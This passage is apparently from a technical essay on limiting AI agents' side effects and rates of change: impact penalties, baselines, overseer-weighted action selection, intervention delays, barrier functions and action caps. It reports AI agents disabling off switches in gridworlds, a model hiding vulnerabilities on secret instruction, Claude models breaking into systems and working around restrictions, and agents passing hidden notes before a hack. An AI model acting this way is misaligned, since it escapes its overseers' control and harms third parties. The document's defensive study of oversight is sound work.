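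| Left, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Compared with staying put, moving reduces reachability by a total of 0.1 + 0.09 over the four states, an average of 0.0475. Breaking the vase reduces it by 1 + 0.9, an average of 0.475, ten times as much. If AUP has one goal per state and averages the differences, it gives 0.095 for moving and 0.52 for breaking the vase, because it also counts the states that became easier to reach. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives 0 for moving and 0.5 for breaking the vase, because it then counts only irreversible effects.

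### Three baselines

The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in the last step (the stepwise inaction baseline).

The unheated room from earlier, which starts at 21 °C with 7 °C outside, illustrates the distinction. The agent either heats the room to keep it at 21 °C or leaves the heating off. The deviation is the difference in temperature.

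| Baseline | Room heated to stay at 21 °C | Room left unheated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 K | 5.0 K after four hours |
| Inaction from the start | 5.0 K after four hours | 0 K |
| Inaction from the previous hour | 1.5 K in every hour | 0 K |

The first two baselines measure the world's distance from either its starting state or the state it would have reached without the agent's actions. The stepwise baseline measures how much the last action changed the world. Dividing that change by the length of the step gives something close to a rate. For very short steps, the result equals the heating power divided by the room's thermal capacitance, or about 1.6 K per hour. Neither Krakovna's nor Turner's team calls the stepwise baseline a rate, so this reading is an inference.

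Deviation from the stepwise baseline measures the agent's own contribution to the rate of change, so it is always zero when the agent does nothing. The heated room stays at a constant temperature, but the agent incurs a deviation of 1.5 K every hour for keeping it there. An ordinary rate limit would not restrict the agent in the heated room and might require it to turn on the heating in the unheated one.

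### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. With the starting-state baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, a behavior called interference. They had a reason to prevent the meal because the world cannot return to its starting state once the person has eaten the sushi.

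In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent received a penalty at every step in which the vase stayed whole. An agent without any penalty scored 0.98 here, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, so the penalty itself caused the problem.

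The stepwise baseline avoids both failures, but on its own it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. A rollout fixes this by simulating doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and comparing the two futures.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices for AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random goals. The table covers the three where the versions differed.

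| AUP version | Interferes | Offsets | Disables its off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | no | no | no |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction from the start | no | yes | no |
| Only losses count | no | no | yes |
| Learned without rollouts | no | no | yes |

The version without rollouts failed because a delayed effect can look small after one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point per step for staying switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch preserves 250 points of discounted future reward. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch in the next, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1 point.

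*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a problem that rollouts do not solve. An agent has to go to a store, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method predicts the broken vase and penalizes the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

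They therefore recommended going back to inaction from the start. Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because the draft was never part of the task. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would have been achievable if it had never acted. In deterministic worlds, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. A neural network version interfered with the sushi in 5% of runs, compared with 64% without the baseline. In the largest puzzle, it still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without this kind of reward.

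### A larger test in SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. A world with 20 on-off switches has about a million states and a trillion pairs. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, so it scales better.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cells spread or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side effect is damage to green cells, which the reward ignores. A small neural network derived the single auxiliary goal from random exploration. The paper compared AUP with PPO, the unconstrained learning method from the office cooling study.

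| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of a run with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The team trained the agent on change per step but scored it on the total difference at the end. The results are some evidence that penalizing change at each step can also reduce the total, at least over runs of several hundred steps.

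They also tried penalizing the agent for the number of cells that differed from the start. Agents trained this way caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. Distance from the starting state is a reasonable measure only if little changes apart from what the agent does.

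### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language-model agents. Overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes. The method picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score, q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. Because it compares two actions in the same state, this too measures change per step. The weight λ adjusts itself after every step:

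λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ℓ(t) − α)

Here ℓ(t) is the harm observed, α is the target rate and η is the size of the adjustment. Shi and colleagues used nearly the same rule to set temperature margins.

If the baseline action is harmless, the average harm over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1)/n

where λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. This allows a lot of harm early on. With λ̄ = 0.8, a starting weight of zero and η = 0.1, the limit after 100 steps is 9 percentage points above the target.

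In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. With a probability of 50%, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch in ten separate calls, each containing the patch and four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the baseline. For comparison, the last column below shows the calculated share of issues that would be solved by choosing randomly between the most thorough patch and the baseline, with the thorough patch chosen just often enough to give the same rate of vulnerabilities.

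| Target | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept close to its targets but solved only one to four more issues than random choice would have, so the experiment is good evidence for the feedback rule but weak evidence that the overseers could tell which patches were vulnerable. Random choice, however, would require knowing the rate of vulnerabilities in advance. When Overman and Bayati raised the probability of a secret instruction from 20% to 80% partway through, the method still accepted only 6.1% vulnerable patches against a 5% target, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adaptive threshold.

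The method was also tested on two text games with moral choices. In one, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In the other, a 10% target reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

The penalty is general, but the feedback rule adjusts the penalty's weight only in response to harms that someone has defined and can detect. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that feedback about harm is often sparse, and that a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

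### Slow accumulation under a per-step cap

If change per step is close to a rate, a designer could cap it. In the vase example, a cap of 0.1 per step allows the robot to move, which causes a change of 0.0475, but not to break the vase, which causes a change of 0.475. The cap works because breaking the vase cannot be spread over several steps.

Many harms build up through small changes. A cap of c per step allows a total change of n·c after n steps. If a coding agent may delete at most 0.1% of a project's original 10,000 files per step, it can delete ten at a time and have none left after 1,000 steps. Making the cap a share of the remaining files, as AUP's scaling would, only slows the loss, leaving about 37% of the files after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. In a building, the temperature band keeps small changes from adding up too far, but a variable that nobody measures has no such band.

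A penalty works differently from a cap. If nothing else changes and there is no discounting or scaling, dividing a change into small steps never lowers the total penalty, since the small differences add up to at least the overall difference. Slow destruction is therefore penalized at least as much as fast destruction. But the agent will continue as long as the reward for each step exceeds the penalty.

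A budget for total change would stop it, but harmless actions use up the same budget. The budget has to be below 0.475 to rule out breaking the vase, and the robot then has to stop working after nine moves. If γ is set to 1, moving no longer uses up the budget, but neither does any other reversible change, even one that would take years to undo. Some useful work is also irreversible, so a cook who breaks eggs every morning will eventually run out of budget. Refilling the budget over time, as with the token buckets, makes sense for effects that fade, but not for permanent ones such as deleted files.

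The designer could instead limit how far the world is from where it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This catches changes that accumulate slowly and allows harmless back-and-forth movement, but it brings back the agent's incentive to offset its effects. The comparison also becomes more speculative the longer the agent runs, because it requires predicting a world in which the agent has been idle for months.

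A compromise, by analogy with window limits in buildings, would be to compare the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing for the last W steps. In the heated room, the measured effect is 1.5 K for a window of one hour, 5.0 K for four hours and 13.0 K for a day. This is an inference, and neither Krakovna's nor Turner's team tested such a baseline. If the window reached back to when the door was opened, the agent would have a reason to close the door. An agent that had rescued a vase could also have a reason to put it back on the belt while the rescue was still inside the window.

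### Disputes over variables, baselines and weights

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that a general measure of change still leaves the designer with difficult choices. For example, an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may prefer a process that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still risks toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, since that is also a change.

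AUP partly solves this problem, because the designer does not have to choose physical variables. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough. But the goals still matter. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned goal in SafeLife with a random function of the screen, the method worked well in only one of the four tasks.

Researchers also disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues wanted it to represent a safe policy, and pointed out that doing nothing is not safe for an agent driving a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues had argued in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. This default gives the wrong result for an agent that has taken over a house's heating in winter, since a frozen house counts as no impact and a warm one as a large impact. A better baseline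 would be what the old thermostat would have done, much like the backup controller of Shi and colleagues.

Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline action. With a target of 10% vulnerable patches, all four gave between 9.8% and 11.1%. These results are reassuring about the feedback rule, but a harmless patch was always available in their test, and a driver may have no harmless action to choose.

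To prevent harmful offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, for example at every step in which the rescued vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore side effects, that some tasks never reach a finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid shutdown. They proposed using a causal model to separate the consequences of the finished task, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo.

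They also pointed out that in a chaotic world, even a small action eventually changes the weather, so every action has a large impact. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent would help, because the agent barely changes the chance of good or bad weather. At the time, they knew of no method that did this.

The last dispute is about how to set the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the run and removes all other opportunities, so reaching it is worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Lindner and colleagues warned that the useful range can be so narrow that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps skips it, going from an idle agent to a harmful one.

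One option is to adjust the penalty's weight automatically. Overman and Bayati compared this with a fixed weight in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals changed with the seasons. Harm occurred on about 23% of steps with either method, but the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjusted weight and 62 with the fixed one. The harm rate also varied much less between runs with the adjusted weight. However, the rule raises the weight only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible. Lindner and colleagues suggested having the agent ask a person when the penalty is high, which it can do before any harm occurs.

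### Homeostatic objectives

Another option is to limit how much the agent can gain. A homeostatic objective does this by setting a target and treating overshooting as just as bad as falling short. The name comes from the way a body keeps its temperature and blood sugar near set values. The MPC controller of Mulayim and colleagues included such a term for room temperature.

Suppose the chemical plant can make up to 200 tonnes a day and its impact penalty is p per tonne. If each tonne earns 1 point, the total is (1 − p) times the output. The best output is 200 tonnes when p is below 1 and zero when p is above 1. A homeostatic objective with a target of 100 tonnes could be

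−0.01 · (output − 100)² − p · output

which is highest at an output of 100 − 50p.

| Penalty per tonne | Best output, 1 point per tonne | Best output, target of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 45 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the target, a small error in the weight causes a small error in output, not a jump between full production and none. This removes much of the tuning problem that Lindner and colleagues described, at least in this simple case. The agent also has no reason to produce more than the target.

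A bounded objective does not measure side effects, though, so a robot with a modest target will still walk through a vase if that is the shortest path. A bounded objective also does not limit speed. With a squared penalty, the incentive to move is strongest when the agent is furthest from its target, so a cold house would still get full heating power at first. Near the target, an agent might keep making small corrections to get closer. A tolerance band, like the zero energy band in some buildings, removes the reason for those corrections, but the fast approach still needs a separate rate limit.

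## Rate limits that leave time to stop an agent

A person supervising an optimizing agent can stop it, but not instantly. The agent keeps changing things until the stop takes effect, and the damage depends on how fast it works. Designers can use this relationship to choose a rate limit.

Let x be the variable that matters, x_max the value it must not exceed, and v the fastest rate at which the agent can raise it. The intervention delay D is the time from the start of a harmful change to the moment the agent stops. During that time x rises by at most v·D, so the limit holds if

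v ≤ (x_max − x) / D

The maximum permitted rate is the remaining distance to the limit divided by the time needed to stop the agent. Suppose a room is at 23 °C, must stay below 25 °C, and has a caretaker who needs an hour to notice a fault and switch off the heating. The room may warm by at most 2 °C per hour. If the caretaker needs only 15 minutes, it may warm by up to 8 °C per hour.

Some changes continue after the agent is stopped. A car, for example, travels another v²/(2b) meters after the driver brakes, where v is its speed and b is its deceleration. If the car is 50 meters from an obstacle, the driver takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is 19 m/s (69 km/h). If the car could stop instantly, this rule would allow 50 m/s (180 km/h). The house with the slow heater overshot its target for the same reason.

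### How long it takes to stop an agent

The delay is the time a person or system takes to detect the harmful change, decide to intervene, and halt the agent. Halting can be quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers the company's research workloads, including training and evaluation.

Detection can take far longer. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. That interval includes the time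 Anthropic took to report the incident, so detection alone may have been faster.

To see how these delays affect a rate limit, suppose a coding agent starts deleting files it should keep, and the project can tolerate losing 1,000 of them.

| Delay | What it covers | Highest deletion rate that keeps the loss to 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | From the decision to the halt | 29 per second |
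| 81 days | From the action to the report | 12 per day |

The longer delay makes the limit about 200,000 times stricter. The two figures come from different companies and cover different parts of the process, but even an instant halt would barely shorten an 81-day delay.

Other incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it came across some transcripts of tests with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, but found no further incidents of similar severity.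 At OpenAI, agents left each other notes on a message board for months before they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that employees did not know about the board.

Reviewing only a sample of an agent's work adds to the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. If reviewers check a random 1% of runs and recognize every harmful one they see, an agent that does harm in every run will complete an average of 100 runs before they catch it. It has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without being caught.

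Detection can also depend on the rate. Suppose an alarm goes off once the agent has deleted 200 files, a person takes ten minutes to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds. If the total loss must stay within 1,000 files, the agent can delete at most 800 more in those 635 seconds, or about 76 per minute. Slowing the agent limits the deletions after the alarm but does not reduce the first 200. An alarm that goes off at 200 deletions in one day is worse, because an agent that deletes 199 a day never triggers it.

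### Checking actions before they happen

A monitor that checks each action in advance removes the delay in responding to harms it recognizes. After the security incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

A rate limit still helps with the actions such a classifier misses. If it misses 5% of harmful deletions and the next review comes after 81 days, a limit of 247 attempted deletions a day keeps the expected loss to about 1,000, compared with a limit of 12 a day without the classifier. But this assumes the misses are independent. An agent that finds one kind of deletion the classifier does not recognize can repeat it, which brings the safe limit back to 12 a day.

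Many monitors review an agent's actions after it has taken them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a system that reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. The system also cannot automatically stop every kind of request, and an alert that it has registered a block does not confirm that the agent's work has stopped. The developer's software therefore also has to stop carrying out the agent's actions, and the time this takes is part of the halting time.

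If one action can do all the harm, no rate limit leaves enough time. The Philadelphia tip was a single form, so even a limit of one submission a month would have allowed it. It did little damage because it was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, but the delay would have been the same for a more convincing tip. The stopping rule assumes that harm builds gradually. For a single action that causes a change J, the condition is J ≤ x_max − x, regardless of the delay.

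Such actions need approval beforehand, and OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential ones. That works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are consequential, and this can be hard, as the vase and chemical plant examples showed.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed rate limit has to be strict enough for the worst starting point. If a fault can begin when the room is already at 24.9 °C and the caretaker needs an hour to respond, the room may warm by only 0.1 K per hour, even at 21 °C, far from the 25 °C limit. A better rule would allow fast warming at 21 °C and slower warming as the room approaches 25 °C.

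A control barrier function does this. For an upper temperature limit, the condition is

dT/dt ≤ α · (T_max − T)

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α = 1/D, this is the stopping rule, recalculated at every moment. The next table uses α = 1 per hour and a limit of 25 °C. The last column shows how much heat the West Lafayette house could receive when it is 7 °C outside and there are no other heat gains.

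| Room temperature (°C) | Fastest permitted warming (K per hour) | Most heat permitted (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| 23 | 2.0 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| 24.5 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 25.5 | −0.5 | 5.1 |

With a 20 kW heater, the condition makes no difference until the room reaches about 23.2 °C. At 25 °C the heater may only replace the heat the house loses, and above that the house has to cool. A room that starts at 21 °C and always warms as fast as permitted reaches 23.5 °C after an hour and 24.5 °C after two, then approaches 25 °C without crossing it. Under a fixed limit of 2 K per hour, it would reach 25 °C after two hours and keep warming.

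The general version uses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set of states and zero at its edge, and requires that dh/dt ≥ −α·h. Choosing h = T_max − T gives the condition above. MathWorks' *Improve PID Design to Handle Plant Constraints* describes how to add such a function to an existing controller. A block after the controller replaces each action with the closest one that satisfies the condition, much like the projection for learned policies.

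A digital controller must check the temperature at least once every 1/α, which is 15 minutes when α = 4 per hour. At that setting, a room at 24 °C may warm by 4 K per hour. If the controller keeps warming it at that rate for an hour before checking again, the room will reach 28 °C.

Like any hard limit, the condition can also be impossible to meet, for instance when the sun heats a house that has no cooling. MathWorks warns that the method needs accurate models of the constraints and may conflict with the controller's other goals.

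A barrier can still let the temperature change too quickly for comfort. The 4 K per hour it permits at 21 °C is nearly twice what ASHRAE allows over an hour. A designer who wants to meet both limits can use whichever is stricter at the time.

### A guardrail that predicts failure

An agent that works with text has no temperature from which to calculate a distance. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate the distance to failure from a written description of the situation. They defined a margin ℓ, which is positive when things are fine and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z is

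V(z) = max over policies of the lowest future ℓ

V is the smallest margin the agent will have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail estimates V for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it replaces the action with one from a fallback policy that tries only to stay safe. The team trained the estimate and the fallback together, by reinforcement learning in simulation.

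One of their shopping tests shows why it helps to look more than one step ahead. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. The table shows what Llama 3.1 8B, an unguarded language model, did. The last column, calculated from the item prices, shows the largest amount by which the final cart could still be under budget.

| Item removed | Cart total | Best possible margin at checkout |
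|---|---|---|
| (start) | $469.89 | $18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | −$0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | −$68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

Every removal brought the total closer to the budget, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have shown steady progress. But the third removal made failure unavoidable, because the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. The trained guardrail removed a different set of items and finished at $40.94.

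The model stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts with the guardrail and five without it. GPT-4o, a much larger model without special training, also stayed within budget for seven, so this test provides little evidence about whether the training was worthwhile.

The driving results are stronger. The model steered a simulated car around obstacles, using only a text description of their distances and angles. When the guardrail's own policy did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version that received the exact positions did so in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, did so in 39.5%. Current models would probably do better than GPT-5. The guardrail underestimated the danger of some actions because it overestimated how well its fallback could recover from them.

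Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrail to supervise other models, and compared it with a monitor trained only to recognize whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired that monitor with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it did all the steering, but this barely improved the other models' success. By the time the monitor reacted, the car was often too close to the obstacle for the recovery policy to avoid it.

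The monitor on its own had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, whereas a real car cannot stop instantly in front of an obstacle.

In a third task, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail had to intervene in well over half of all steps. The researchers gave it the correct maneuver, so the task mostly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

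The method needs a simulator that reliably shows when an action leads to harm, and Pandya and colleagues note that many areas have none. It is easy to simulate a budget or a collision, but not the consequences of a false police tip.

### Price bands in stock markets

For more than a decade, stock exchanges have limited how fast automated traders can move prices. The rules followed the crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In September 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that more than 20,000 trades had been made at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments before.

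Their report traced part of the fall to a program that sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program had a rate limit that aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Other automated traders rapidly bought and resold the contracts, which raised market volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same trader had once needed more than five hours for a sale of similar size. Others have disputed how much of the crash the program caused, but the case illustrates the danger of tying a rate limit to a quantity that can grow during an emergency.

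The fall in the futures ended after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

In 2012, the SEC approved price bands for individual stocks. During most of the day, most large stocks may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best price on offer stays at a band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. No person has to detect the move or decide to halt trading, and the pause gives people time to judge whether the new price makes sense.

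The reference price moves with the market, like the moving baseline suggested in the previous section, so the bands catch sudden moves but not gradual ones. The reference changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%. Even so, a stock can fall steadily by about 1.6% a minute, or nearly 40% in half an hour, without touching its lower band. Separate rules halt the whole market if a broad index falls too far in a day, but they do not protect a stock that falls on its own.

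On August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands caused 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, according to SEC staff. Many of these products are funds that hold shares in many companies. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they cannot do this safely when trading in either has stopped. The halts probably made it harder for some prices to recover. Exchanges later changed the rules for reopening a stock after a pause.

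A price band that works well for one stock can cause trouble when a common shock triggers hundreds of bands at once. The same could happen to a company that runs many AI agents with identical limits, if the agents depend on each other's work and all stop together, though this is an inference from markets.

### Caps on software agents

The simplest rate limits for software agents cap the number of actions, the number of requests to a service or the amount of money spent in a given period. A token bucket can enforce all of these, but choosing what to count is difficult.

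A cap on the number of requests doesn't account for how much each request does. A single command can delete one file or a folder of 10,000, and a single email can go to one colleague or the whole company. Counting deleted files or email recipients gives a better measure of the harm. A spending cap limits how much money the agent can waste, but not what it can do with its purchases, and ten dollars is enough to register a web address for a fake bank.

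A cap on each agent also says nothing about their total. If 50 agents may each delete 12 files a day, together they can delete 600, and the 1,000 files in the earlier example are gone in less than two days. For N agents that change the same thing, the stopping rule becomes

v ≤ (x_max − x) / (N · D)

for each of them. If an agent can start new agents, N can grow while nobody is watching, so it is safer to put the cap on the shared resource, such as the file server or the bank account. A shared cap lets one faulty agent use up everyone's allowance, so the designer may want individual caps as well.

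Caps also give agents a reason to get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", a tendency to find a way past a restriction when the model cannot finish its task. An agent that uses up its allowance halfway through a job is in the same position.

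The software that counts actions and enforces the cap should therefore run outside the agent, where the agent cannot edit it. A file server that refuses the thirteenth deletion of the day enforces a 12-file limit even if the agent ignores its instructions. The server also has to refuse deletions if the counter breaks. OpenAI similarly designed Control Room to stop model output if the system itself goes down. During training, a model that earns more reward when it evades a limit may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified its classifier for use in training to avoid giving the model that incentive.

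When detection is slow, even a well-enforced cap may be too strict to be useful. A limit of twelve deletions a day would keep most coding agents from doing their normal work. The agent could instead have an allowance that only a review can refill. If it may delete 100 files and must then wait for someone to check them, the loss before a review is at most 100 files, whether the review takes a minute or 81 days. But the waiting slows the agent down, and each review takes a person's attention. An agent that normally deletes 1,000 files a day would need ten reviews daily, and people who approve harmless deletions all day may stop looking closely.

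This works only if the agent can safely wait. A coding agent can usually sit idle until someone has time, but an agent that controls a house's heating in January cannot. When its allowance runs out, the software should hand control back to the old thermostat.
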